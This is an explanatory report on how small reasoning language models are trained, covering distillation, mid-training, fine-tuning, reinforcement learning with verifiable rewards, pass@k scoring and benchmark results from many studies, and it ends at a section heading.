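# Teaching small language models to reason: training data, training stages and algorithms

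## What is a small reasoning model, and how is one trained?

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a short word or a fragment of a longer one. Training adjusts numbers inside the model called parameters, or weights, and a model's size is usually measured by how many it has. A small reasoning model is a language model with a few billion parameters or fewer that writes out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives an answer. In recent models, the trace is often thousands of tokens long and includes checks, backtracking and second attempts.

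A reasoning model's final answer depends heavily on the trace that precedes it. In *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation*, Silvestri and Cetin (2026) cut short the reasoning of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, and forced the model to answer immediately. With the same weights throughout, it solved 19% of a set of grade-school word problems with 32 tokens of reasoning, 55% with 256, and 94.5% with up to 8,192.

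### What counts as small, and why people want it

Researchers have not agreed on an upper size limit for small language models. *Collaborative Language Models for Semantic IoT Data Processing* (2026) cites published limits of roughly 5 to 10 billion parameters. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) instead defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and responds fast enough to serve one user, which in 2025 included most models under 10 billion parameters. *Less Is More* (2026), a study of models inside a phone app, sets the limit at 3 billion.

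This report sets the limit for a small model at about 4 billion parameters because of memory and speed. At 8-bit precision each parameter takes one byte of memory, so a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 70 gigabytes and a 4-billion-parameter model needs about 4. *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2025) reports that above 4 billion parameters, very few combinations of model and device produce more than 10 tokens a second. That speed is slow for a chatbot and a bigger problem for a model that writes thousands of tokens before it answers.

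People want small models mainly because they can run them on their own hardware. Private messages can stay on the phone, and the provider saves the cost of a server, as *On-device System of Compositional Multi-tasking in Large Language Models* (2025) points out. The model also works offline. Such models are already in wide use, including Gemini Nano in Google's Chrome browser and the on-device models in Apple Intelligence (*As We May Search*, 2026). However, *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) notes that logs, telemetry and an insecure disk can still leak what a local model reads.

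Small models also fail in ways that large ones mostly don't. A large model asked for output in JSON, a standard data format, nearly always produces it. *Less Is More* reports that a small one may translate the field names into another language or stop halfway through.

### One problem through four stages

*Teaching Small Language Models to Reason* (Magister, Mallinson and colleagues, 2022) used training problems like this one: Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys two cans of 3. How many does he have? A good trace would be "Two cans hold 6 balls, and 5 + 6 = 11."

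In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. Training adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. The text may include Roger's problem, perhaps on a worksheet with no solution attached. The resulting model, called a base model, may well answer 11 when given the problem, but it may also write another worksheet question, because worksheets often list one question after another.

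In mid-training, the model still learns to predict the next token, but the text is now a huge number of problems with worked solutions, usually written by a stronger model. Training a small model (the student) on the output of a stronger one (the teacher) is called distillation. Xu, Peng and colleagues (*Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning*, 2025) gathered about 10 million rollouts, or complete sampled answers, to train a 3.8-billion-parameter Microsoft model of the same name. When a question had no reasoning trace, they had the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 answer it about eight times. They kept only the correct answers for this stage. In this kind of data, Roger's problem would always come with its reasoning trace, alongside more than a million other problems.

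Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. Xu and colleagues picked problems above college level, so Roger would not have made the cut. They also stopped packing several examples into one input, as they had done in mid-training, so that the model would learn where an answer ends. Call the question x and the tokens of the example answer, trace included, y₁ to y_T. The SFT loss is the negative log-probability of those tokens:

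L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to each token, given the question and all the earlier tokens of the example. Suppose the example so far ends in "5 + 6 =" and the next token is "11". If the model gives "11" a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss (using natural logarithms). If the probability is 0.01, it adds 4.6. Training calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would change the total loss, then adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower it.

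Every token has its own term in that sum, so the sum depends on the trace's phrasing as well as its arithmetic. No term measures whether the model would have reached 11 by itself. During SFT, the model always continues from the teacher's correct steps, never from its own mistakes.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) removes the worked solution. The model sees only the question and writes, say, eight rollouts. A program extracts the final answer from each and compares it with the correct answer, 11. In the Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning recipe, a match receives +1 and anything else −1. The update then makes the tokens of successful rollouts more probable and those of failed ones less probable. GRPO, a common algorithm for this, scores each rollout against the others for the same problem. The program checks only the final answer, so a rollout that reaches 11 by doubling the 5 and adding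 1 receives the full reward even though its reasoning is wrong.

Many recipes, including Microsoft's, add a round of preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, between SFT and RLVR. The sequence works even at the bottom of the size range. In *From Base to Reasoning Model*, Siri ran it on Meta's Llama 3.2 1B using a single machine with eight GPUs. Mid-training used about 35 billion tokens, SFT about 2.5 billion, and RLVR around 200,000 mathematics problems. Accuracy on grade-school problems rose from about 2% to 72%.

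### Pass@1 and pass@k

A model that samples its tokens can get a problem right on one try and wrong on the next, so any score needs a rule about tries. Pass@1 is the chance that one sampled answer is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k is. Drawing exactly k answers and looking for a correct one gives a noisy estimate. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, drew a larger number n, counted the c correct answers, and computed for each problem

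pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k answers that contain no correct one. The score on a test is the average over its problems.

If 2 of 8 samples are correct, the formula gives 1 − 6/8 = 0.25 for k = 1. For k = 4, there are 70 ways to choose four samples, and 15 of them use only the six wrong ones, so pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 0.79. The shortcut 1 − (1 − 0.25)⁴ gives 0.68. It is too low on average because it assumes each sample is put back before the next is drawn, so the same wrong sample can be drawn twice.

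On a single problem that the model solves with probability p, the true pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so pass@1 and pass@k always rise and fall together. When averaged over many problems, however, they can rank models differently. For example, a model that solves each of ten problems 25% of the time has a pass@1 of 0.25 and a pass@16 of 0.99. A second model that solves four of the ten problems 90% of the time and never solves the other six has a higher pass@1, 0.36, but a pass@16 of only 0.40.

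RLVR can push a model from the first pattern towards the second, because it maximizes the average success rate of single tries, which is pass@1. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models of 7 billion parameters and up before and after RLVR. The RLVR-trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the original models scored higher once k reached the tens or hundreds. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, observed the shift within one training run of a 7-billion-parameter model. Between the 5th and 20th pass over the data, pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The two groups disagree about whether such a fall means that RLVR teaches nothing new.

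The evidence from a truly small model is milder. In *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and, separately, by fine-tuning it on its own shortest correct answers. GRPO scored higher on pass@1 (0.634 versus 0.571), but with 32 tries the two methods were nearly equal (0.969 versus 0.972).

A high pass@k is also less useful to a user than it sounds, because someone has to pick out the correct answer from the k. On mathematics problems, some of the successes could also be lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues checked this by hand on the grade-school problems that their base model solved less than 5% of the time. The model had produced at least one sound reasoning trace for 24 of 25 problems, so luck explains little of its success on them.

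### The tests

Five tests come up again and again in work on small reasoners.

- GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic. Roger's tennis balls would fit in.
- MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems in five levels of difficulty.
- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong high-school students with 30 problems a year. Every answer is a whole number, which makes checking easy.
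- GPQA Diamond has graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written so that a web search doesn't give the answer away. Guessing among its four options scores 25%.
- LiveCodeBench collects programming-contest problems by date and runs the model's code against test cases. One much-used version has 279 problems, from August 2024 to January 2025.

One AIME problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, so a score from a single attempt at the exam is noisy, and careful evaluators average over repeated samples. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) drew 64 answers per problem on AIME and GPQA Diamond, 16 on MATH-500 and 8 on LiveCodeBench, and reported the mean score as pass@1.

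### From T5 to the DeepSeek-R1 distilled models

In 2022, reasoning traces seemed useful only for large models. Prompting a model to work step by step helped models with tens of billions of parameters but made those with under 10 billion less accurate. Magister and colleagues tried training small models on reasoning traces instead. Their teacher was PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, and their main student was T5 XXL, which had 11 billion and counted as small at the time.

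Researchers gave PaLM each GSM8K training problem with its correct answer and asked for the reasoning. Including the answer raised the share of reasoning traces that reached the correct answer from 60% to 79%, mostly because PaLM corrected a wrong step or added a missing one. They discarded the traces that still ended in a wrong answer and fine-tuned T5 on the remaining 5,337 examples. T5 then scored 21.99% on GSM8K, compared with 8.11% when trained on answers alone. Training it on traces from GPT-3, a weaker teacher, produced a score of 18.42%.

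A calculator that corrected the sums in T5's output lifted the first figure to 38.21%. So a good part of what remained wrong was plain arithmetic inside otherwise usable reasoning. PaLM itself scored 56.9%, well out of reach. The method also did little for factual questions: on StrategyQA, a test of commonsense reasoning, T5 trained on PaLM's traces scored 67.15%, slightly below the 68.12% it managed without them. (The running text of the paper reports a gain to 71.98%, but its own results table gives that number to the explanations that came with the dataset.)

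The approach became famous in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 and six smaller models distilled from it. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account, appeared that September. Only one of the six distilled models, with 1.5 billion parameters, is small as this report uses the word. DeepSeek trained it from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a base model already specialized in mathematics.

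The recipe was the one from 2022 with far more data and much longer traces. DeepSeek sampled several answers per problem from a partly trained version of R1, kept the correct ones, and filtered out traces that were hard to read. With general material such as writing and translation added, the set came to 804,745 examples, about half of them mathematics. The mathematics examples averaged 6,094 tokens; at 10 tokens a second, a phone would need about ten minutes to write one. Each student went through the whole set two or three times with the SFT loss and nothing else. *DeepSeek-R1* gives these pass@1 scores, in percent, for the smallest student and two much larger models of the day:

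| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 distilled, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 16.0 | 78.3 | 65.0 | 38.9 |

DeepSeek overstated the result when it wrote that the 1.5-billion-parameter model had beaten "the best closed-source models". The model won only on mathematics, against two models that don't write long traces. OpenAI's o1, which does write them, scored 79.2% on the same AIME problems. On science questions the small model scored not far above guessing, and on programming it solved about half as many problems as GPT-4o.

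Still, a score of 28.9% on AIME was new for a model that fits on a phone, and DeepSeek reached it without reinforcement learning on the student. DeepSeek left that stage out to show what distillation could do by itself, and said that adding it could raise the scores substantially.

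## Why does training on web text alone not produce a good small reasoner?

DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student started from a base model that already specialized in mathematics. General-purpose base models of that size start with much weaker math skills. *OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested two of Meta's Llama 3.2 base models with a few worked examples in the prompt. The 1-billion-parameter model solved 7.7% of GSM8K and 4.6% of MATH-500, and the 3-billion-parameter model solved 30.5% and 7.4%.

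Researchers offer three explanations for scores like these. Web pages usually show a finished solution, or only the answer, and leave out the working and the failed attempts. A base model trained on such pages rarely checks its work or goes back to correct a mistake, so reinforcement learning has few examples of this behavior to reward. And a small model has to store facts and procedures in the same few parameters, so learning more of one may leave less room for the other.

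### What web pages leave out

Web pages seldom show how people reached a solution, because people publish the solution after they have found it. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) sampled 200,000 documents from OpenWebMath and FineMath, two collections of mathematical web pages. They used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to count four behaviors in each document: checking a result, backtracking from a failed approach, setting an intermediate goal, and working backwards from the answer. Checking and backtracking were rare even in these collections, which other researchers had built specifically for mathematical reasoning.

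If web text teaches reasoning poorly because it leaves out steps, adding those steps should help. Saponati (2026), in *building a cognitive core 1*, pretrained models of 0.8 billion parameters on a mathematics corpus and on three rewritten versions of it. One version added explicit thinking, one turned each document into study notes, and one rephrased the text to make it easier for a small model to learn from. A Qwen model of the same size did all the rewriting, so no gain can be credited to a larger teacher. The models trained on rewritten text matched the final GSM8K score of the model trained on the original corpus with three to six times fewer training tokens, and its MATH-500 score with about 2.5 times fewer. These savings don't include the compute used to generate the text. Tidier formatting explains little of the improvement, because the model trained on the original corpus got most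 of the newly solved problems wrong even under a lenient grader.

However, the rephrased documents stayed close to their original length and helped at least as much as the much longer study notes. So some of the benefit seems to come from clearer writing, with or without extra steps. Saponati also leaves open how much of the benefit comes from hidden distillation. The Qwen model that did the rewriting was already fully trained and could pass on some of what it had learned.

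### What reinforcement learning can reinforce

The detours missing from web text also matter in RLVR, which can only increase the frequency of behaviors that already appear in a model's successful rollouts. If a base model backtracks in one out of 1,000 rollouts and RLVR samples four rollouts per problem, only 0.4% of problems yield any example of backtracking. If the model backtracks in one out of ten rollouts, 34% of problems do.

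Gandhi and colleagues gave identical reinforcement learning to two base models of the same size, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The task was Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models began with similarly low scores. After about 30 of the 250 training steps, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate, and it finished at about 60%, compared with about 30% for Llama.

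Before any of this training, Qwen showed all four behaviors far more often than Llama did. Backtracking stayed limited even in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, so a bigger Llama would not have solved at least that part of the problem.

That is only a correlation, so the group then changed the behaviors directly. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that displayed chosen behaviors, fine-tuned Llama briefly on them, and repeated the reinforcement learning. When the examples included backtracking, Llama matched or overtook Qwen. Llama reached only 30–35% with two control sets, one with empty traces and one with placeholder text as long as the real traces, so longer answers alone did not explain the improvement.

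The most surprising set contained only wrong solutions, yet Llama did just as well after training on it. Llama evidently learned a way of searching from these solutions, since it couldn't have learned correct answers from them.

Gandhi and colleagues then tried the same thing with pretraining text. They sorted OpenWebMath pages by whether the four behaviors appeared, had the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model rewrite both groups as question, thought and answer, and trained Llama further on 8.3 million tokens from one group or the other. After reinforcement learning, the Llama trained on text with the behaviors performed about as well as Qwen, while the other improved little. The comparison is clean because the same model rewrote both groups in the same format. But Countdown is a favorable test for the hypothesis, since the arithmetic is easy and most of the skill lies in trying a combination,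 checking it and starting again.

Wang and colleagues found the same split between the two model families when they ran GRPO on competition mathematics with 16 rollouts per problem. Qwen2.5-3B's correct answers gradually got longer and its scores rose. Llama-3.2-3B began giving a final answer first and then repeating itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit. Its scores barely improved, and on GSM8K they fell.

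Their remedy was mid-training, in two steps. First they trained Llama on 200 billion tokens, nearly three-quarters of them from mathematical web pages that a 70-billion-parameter Llama had cleaned up. Then they made three copies and trained each on another 20 billion tokens, gradually lowering the learning rate to make the updates smaller. Questions with answers made up 30% of those tokens. The answers were long traces for one copy, short solutions for another, and a mixture for the third.

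Most of the improvement came from the first step, which at 3 billion parameters raised GSM8K from 30.5% to 56.0% and MATH-500 from 7.4% to 22.4%. After the second step, the short-solution copy scored 31.4% on MATH-500 and the long-trace copy 25.8%. After reinforcement learning, the long-trace copy was slightly ahead of the others and level with Qwen2.5-3B, although at 1 billion parameters it remained slightly behind. Long traces also made reinforcement learning unstable in pilot runs, where answers suddenly grew longer and scores collapsed. Raising the length limit in stages, from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, fixed this.

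The quality of the web pages mattered too. In a smaller trial with 20 billion tokens, mid-training on FineMath gave only marginal gains after reinforcement learning, and the model again fell into repetition. Mid-training on the same amount of MegaMath-Web-Pro, which the group considers a better collection, gave large gains.

The Countdown experiment needed 8.3 million tokens, while OctoThinker used 220 billion, about 26,000 times as many. A model can probably learn to check its work and backtrack from relatively few tokens, and most of OctoThinker's tokens probably went to teaching mathematics that Llama hadn't learned.

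### Do facts and procedures compete?

A small model might know too little mathematics because it has no room for more. *MobileLLM-R1* (Zhao, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes the worry that with fewer parameters, each one has to help store more things, so training on one thing is more likely to damage what the model has learned about another.

A 950-million-parameter model showed signs of this when fine-tuned on different sets of reasoning traces. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in dozens of subjects, it scored 45.6% after training on science traces alone, 40.4% after mathematics and code traces, and 43.7% after all three.

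Stronger evidence comes from *MobileLLM-R2* (Zhao, Chang and colleagues, 2026), by the same Meta group a year later. The group trained a 2.5-billion-parameter model and tested it throughout. Mid-training had two phases, which used the same sources in different proportions. The share of mathematics and code rose from 43% in the first phase to 88% in the second. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 37.2% to 45.0%, but accuracy on MMLU fell from 61.0% to 54.4%. The model also got worse at answering commonsense questions and predicting ordinary Wikipedia text.

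This trade-off is real, but it doesn't show that the model had reached its capacity. The second phase also cut general web text from 37% of the data to 7%, and networks of any size tend to forget what they are no longer trained on. During pretraining, when the data mixture stayed the same, the model improved on both benchmarks, from 22.4% to 31.6% on MATH-500 and from 48.1% to 58.9% on MMLU.

A proper test would make the same switch in a much larger model and see whether it forgot less. The closest experiment is from NVIDIA. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) devoted over a fifth of an 8-billion-parameter model's pretraining text to a large, varied set of reasoning data, and its MMLU score rose from 61.7% to 65.9%. This doesn't settle whether reasoning and general knowledge stop competing in a larger model, because the rest of the text stayed general and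 about a quarter of the reasoning data covered science and general questions, which would help on MMLU anyway.

For MobileLLM-R2, Zhao and colleagues at Meta tried to reduce the conflict with "bridge data", documents that combine two domains. Some explain code in plain language, some present a mathematics problem as a factual text, and some contain reasoning about an encyclopedia entry. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model generated 92 million of these documents, which made up 16% of pretraining. In a comparison early in training, the model with bridge data scored higher than the one without it on all 19 benchmarks, by 1.27 points on average. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gain to the links between domains, but they didn't test the same amount of synthetic text without such links. Saponati's results suggest that rewritten text can help by itself.

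So competition is plausible, and anyone mixing data for a small model will run into something like it, but simple forgetting could produce most of the same numbers. (The idea behind Saponati's "cognitive core" goes a step further and supposes that a model can shed most of its facts and keep its reasoning.)

### Choosing the text: MobileLLM-R1

A small model can't absorb everything, so the choice of training text matters. Zhao and colleagues used measurements of public datasets to choose the text for the MobileLLM-R1 models, which have 140, 360 and 950 million parameters.

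They first built a measure of each skill without using the benchmarks. From each dataset they kept the documents that a classifier rated highly for educational value, then the 10% of those that a language model rated most relevant to reasoning. Filtering by subject and removing near-duplicates left about 10,000 examples per dataset. They grouped these into three probing sets, for code, mathematics and general knowledge. A model's loss on a probing set measures how badly it predicts that kind of text.

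Next they trained models from scratch, each on all the datasets except a different one. Leaving out FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, hurt all three skills the most, including mathematics and code. So a small reasoner does need web text, perhaps because its breadth connects the specialized subjects, as the group suggests. The test somewhat favors this result, because they chose the probing documents with FineWeb-Edu's own classifier. It was also surprising that code helped with mathematics more than mathematical web pages helped with code, and that Wikipedia did little for either.

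To set the proportions, they estimated how much each training document x helps the model predict a probing document z. Written so that a positive score means "helps", this influence is

I(x, z) = ∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x)

L is the loss. The gradient ∇L(x) lists how the loss on x changes with each parameter, and the matrix H, called the Hessian, describes how the gradients themselves change as the parameters move. The score is high when an update that improves the prediction of x would also improve the prediction of z. Nobody can compute H⁻¹ directly for a model of this size, so they used an approximation, and they scored only the small sample from each dataset. They added up the scores for the three skills over ten points in training, counting later points more. Each dataset g then received a share of the training tokens

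w_g = ρ_g / Σ ρ

where ρ_g is the dataset's influence per token and the sum runs over all datasets.

The chosen datasets held about 2 trillion tokens. The group sampled them in these proportions, with repeats, for a pretraining run of 4.2 trillion tokens, compared with 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3. Mid-training added two phases of 100 billion tokens each. Before each phase, the group used the current model to score the documents again and dropped any that no longer helped. They stopped after two phases because most documents by then scored zero or below.

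The finished 950-million-parameter model scored 15.5% on AIME. OLMo-2, a fully open model with 1.48 billion parameters, scored 0.6%, and Hugging Face's SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion, scored 0.3%.

Later training probably explains much of that gap. MobileLLM-R1 had been through SFT on large sets of long mathematics, science and code traces, and the released versions of its two rivals had not. Zhao and colleagues also ran the fairer comparison, in which every model got one pass over the same traces:

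| Model | Parameters | MATH | GSM8K | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 135 million | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| MobileLLM-R1 | 140 million | 4.8 | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| SmolLM2 | 360 million | 5.2 | 7.4 | 3.4 |
| MobileLLM-R1 | 360 million | 19.2 | 23.8 | 4.0 |
| MobileLLM-R1 | 950 million | 57.8 | 68.5 | 13.7 |
| OLMo-2 | 1.48 billion | 53.0 | 58.8 | 11.4 |
| SmolLM2 | 1.7 billion | 41.4 | 50.5 | 7.4 |

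OLMo-2 now trails by 5 points on MATH and 10 on GSM8K. That is still a good result for MobileLLM-R1, which has about two-thirds as many parameters, but it is far less lopsided than the AIME scores of 15.5% and 0.6%. The comparison doesn't include AIME, so we don't know how much of that gap would remain. Models of this size can also score higher than 15.5%. MobileLLM-R1.5, a later version that also has 950 million parameters, scores 39.8% on AIME 2024 in the group's own tests.

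If reasoning requires a minimum model size, that size depends on the pretraining data. Within the MobileLLM-R1 family, MATH accuracy rises with model size from 4.8% to 19.2% to 57.8%, which looks like a threshold somewhere below 1 billion parameters. But SmolLM2, with 360 million parameters, reaches only 5.2% after the same fine-tuning. Any threshold would also depend on the training material, since OctoThinker's long traces helped at 3 billion parameters but not at 1 billion.

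### Can more fine-tuning make up for weak pretraining?

Akter and colleagues tested this by pretraining four 8-billion-parameter models, which are above the small range, from scratch on 1 trillion tokens each. One model was trained only on the general corpus of web pages, mathematics and code. For the other three, a fifth of the tokens came from reasoning data. The first of these used a huge and varied set with short answers, averaging about 550 tokens; the second used a much smaller set of long traces from strong teachers, averaging more than 10,000 tokens; and the third used both sets. All four models then went through SFT on the long traces.

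Averaged over mathematics, science, code and instruction following, the model without early reasoning data scored 29.9. The models with early reasoning data scored 37.3 with long traces, 46.7 with the varied set and 51.0 with both. Doubling the SFT data for the first model raised its score to 34.0, still below the other three. The paper reports a gain of 7.4 points from doubling, but it starts from an average over several kinds of SFT. Measured from the 29.9 score, which used the same kind of SFT, the gain is 4.1. The gap remained after reinforcement learning, when the model without early reasoning data scored 12.3% on AIME 2024 and the one with both kinds scored 45.2%.

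The group concludes that SFT can't replace reasoning data in pretraining, but their experiment doesn't quite establish that, because the amounts of reasoning data were so unequal. Pretraining included about 200 billion tokens of it, a fifth of the 1 trillion total. The SFT stage used 4.8 million examples, or about 50 billion tokens if they averaged 10,000 each, so even doubling it gives only about 100 billion. The model that was supposed to catch up through SFT therefore still saw less reasoning text than the models that had it in pretraining.

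Part of the gap may also have little to do with reasoning. After SFT, the model without early reasoning data scored 15.9% on GPQA Diamond, worse than guessing, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. Its MMLU score fell from 61.7% after pretraining to 41.1% at the end of training. Mathematics is a better guide to its reasoning. The model still solved 84% of GSM8K, so it could clearly produce answers there, and its low AIME score looks like a real weakness in reasoning.

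MobileLLM-R2 provides a similar test on a small model. Zhao and colleagues took five checkpoints, or saved copies, from different points in its training and gave each the same SFT:

| Checkpoint | MATH-500 before SFT | MATH-500 after SFT | AIME 2024 after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 trillion tokens | 22.4 | 85.4 | 29.6 |
| 0.8 trillion tokens | 28.4 | 84.8 | 36.3 |
| 1.2 trillion tokens | 31.6 | 87.6 | 36.5 |
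| Mid-training, phase 1 | 37.2 | 90.2 | 45.0 |
| Mid-training, phase 2 | 45.0 | 90.2 | 49.8 |

Earlier training still affects results after this SFT. The first and last checkpoints differ by 20 points on AIME, but by less than 5 on MATH-500. The comparison of MobileLLM-R1 with OLMo-2 used only the easier kind of test, so it may understate how much pretraining matters on hard problems.

However, only about 59% of the pretraining mixture for these checkpoints was general web pages, and throughout pretraining the model learned to match the token probabilities of a 30-billion-parameter teacher. Even the checkpoint in the first row therefore had help that an ordinary base model doesn't get.

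### Was the ability there all along?

In the first row, SFT raised a model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 22% to 85%. This also supports a different view, that pretraining may have already given the model most of the ability it needed and fine-tuning mostly brought it out.

Several other results suggest that a base model's score can miss abilities that later training puts to use. Llama learned to play Countdown well after seeing only wrong solutions, so it must already have been able to do the arithmetic. In one OctoThinker trial, models with 70 billion and 100 billion tokens of mid-training had similar scores before reinforcement learning, but the 100-billion-token model did better afterwards. When Akter and colleagues added long traces to the varied pretraining set, the average score right after pretraining stayed at 64.1, but after SFT the model with the extra traces led by 4 points.

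Zhao and colleagues try to measure this hidden part by subtracting pass@1 from pass@16. The difference represents problems the model can solve but usually doesn't. Late in pretraining, pass@1 kept rising while pass@16 leveled off or fell, and further pretraining added little to results after fine-tuning. They used the difference, along with 20 benchmark scores, to predict how well later checkpoints would use software tools after fine-tuning. The predictions tracked the real results, though only within a single training run.

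SFT is a poor test of whether training draws out an ability the model already has or creates a new one, because it supplies worked solutions. MobileLLM-R2's SFT used about 11 million examples, which is enough to teach the model a great deal that is new to it. Reinforcement learning is a cleaner test because it gives the model no solutions to copy.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, ran that test on models of 100 million parameters whose entire pretraining they controlled. They pretrained the models only on synthetic word problems, each a chain of arithmetic operations set in a place such as a zoo or a school. Problems in one setting had 2 to 20 operations. Problems in a second setting had only two, and the researchers varied how many of these they included. They then trained the models with reinforcement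 learning on problems of every length from both settings.

Reinforcement learning failed in the second setting when that setting made up none or only 0.1% of the pretraining data. With 1%, the models learned to solve problems in that setting with up to 20 operations. The measure was pass@128, and an answer counted only if every step was also right, so lucky guesses can't explain the result.

These results contradict part of each view. Pretraining contained no 20-step solutions in the second setting, so reinforcement learning did more than retrieve solutions the model had already learned. Whether it adds ability in real models is a larger dispute. But it needed pretraining to include two-step problems in the second setting and to teach the model to handle long chains in the other. The 1% figure won't carry over to web text, which is far more varied than these problems.

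Experiments with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, led to the same conclusion. The model could do the arithmetic, but reinforcement learning alone never got it to backtrack much. Adding a few million tokens of training text that showed backtracking was enough to change that.

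## Which reasoning traces can a small model learn from?

Fine-tuning a small model on traces from a much stronger model, to show it how to check its work and backtrack, often works badly. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ten student models on answers to the same 7,500 problems from MATH, the collection that MATH-500 comes from. They trained each student on long traces and, separately, on short step-by-step solutions. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 13.7 points higher with the long traces than with the short solutions, while the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 7.1 points lower.

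Li and colleagues call this the learnability gap. They also found that small students often learned more from a small teacher's answers than from a large one's. Their remedy, mixed distillation, combines long traces with short ones, or a large teacher's answers with a small one's. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 40.3% after training on long traces alone, and 45.9% when a fifth of the traces were long and the rest were short.

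DeepSeek's results seem to conflict with these. Its 1.5-billion-parameter student, trained on long traces with no special provision for its size, reached 83.9% on MATH-500. But DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, over 100 times as many as Li and colleagues. The learnability gap could be a lasting limit of small models, or it could result from training on too few long traces.

### A thousand very good examples

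For large models, a few long traces can be enough. LIMO and S1K are two hand-picked sets of no more than about 1,000 hard problems each, and both worked well on models with 32 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues tried them on Phi-4-Mini, the 3.8-billion-parameter model that they later turned into Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning:

| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Mini, no further training | 10.0 | 71.8 | 36.9 |
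| After LIMO | 6.7 | 57.8 | 24.8 |
| After S1K | 3.0 | 47.0 | 26.3 |

Training on a dataset that people had chosen for its quality cut the model's MATH-500 score by a third and lowered its GPQA Diamond score to the level of guessing. Xu and colleagues concluded that a small model needs to train on many traces before a small, refined set can help, and they built their multi-stage recipe around this.

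The size of the damage is less certain than the table suggests. Kim, Seo and Lee (2025), in *In Their Own Words*, fine-tuned the same model on S1K-1.1, which pairs the S1K questions with traces from DeepSeek-R1. Its average over four tests rose from 18.7% to 19.3%. AIME 2024 improved from 2.7% to 5.5%, while MATH-500 fell from 53.8% to 51.2%. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 53.8% on MATH-500 in their tests but 71.8% in the other group's. Because these baselines differ so much, it's hard to say how much of the change each group reported comes from the traces and how much from the test settings.

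### Does more data remove the harm?

*Through the Valley* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned each of nine instruction-tuned models, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, on sets of 8,000, 16,000, 32,000, 64,000, 128,000 and about 220,000 long traces. DeepSeek-R1 wrote all the traces, and each had a verified answer. The score was an average over AIME 2024, MATH-500 and AMC 2023, an American competition easier than AIME.

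At 8,000 traces, accuracy fell in all the model families. The score of Google's Gemma 3 1B fell to about a quarter of its original value. Even the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 fell from 50% to 45%, so the harm isn't limited to small models.

Recovery varied with model size. The 14-billion-parameter model scored well above its starting point after 16,000 traces, while Qwen2.5-1.5B needed 32,000 to score slightly above its own. Qwen2.5-0.5B and Gemma 3 1B never recovered, scoring 11% and 15% after 220,000 traces, compared with 14% and 24% before this training.

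More data removes the harm for some small models. Li and colleagues used 7,500 problems, which is close to the dataset size where performance is lowest, the "valley" in the paper's title. At 1.5 billion parameters, the learnability gap seems to come largely from having too few examples.

Luo and colleagues increased the batch size (the number of examples behind each update) along with the size of the dataset, but kept the learning rate fixed. Their settings imply about 4,000 updates of 8 traces each in the smallest run, which used 8,000 traces, and about 3,000 updates of 128 traces each in the run with 128,000 traces. Updates based on 8 traces are much noisier, so this noise could explain some of the drop in performance at 8,000 traces, and a lower learning rate might have made the drop smaller.

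### Why accuracy falls first

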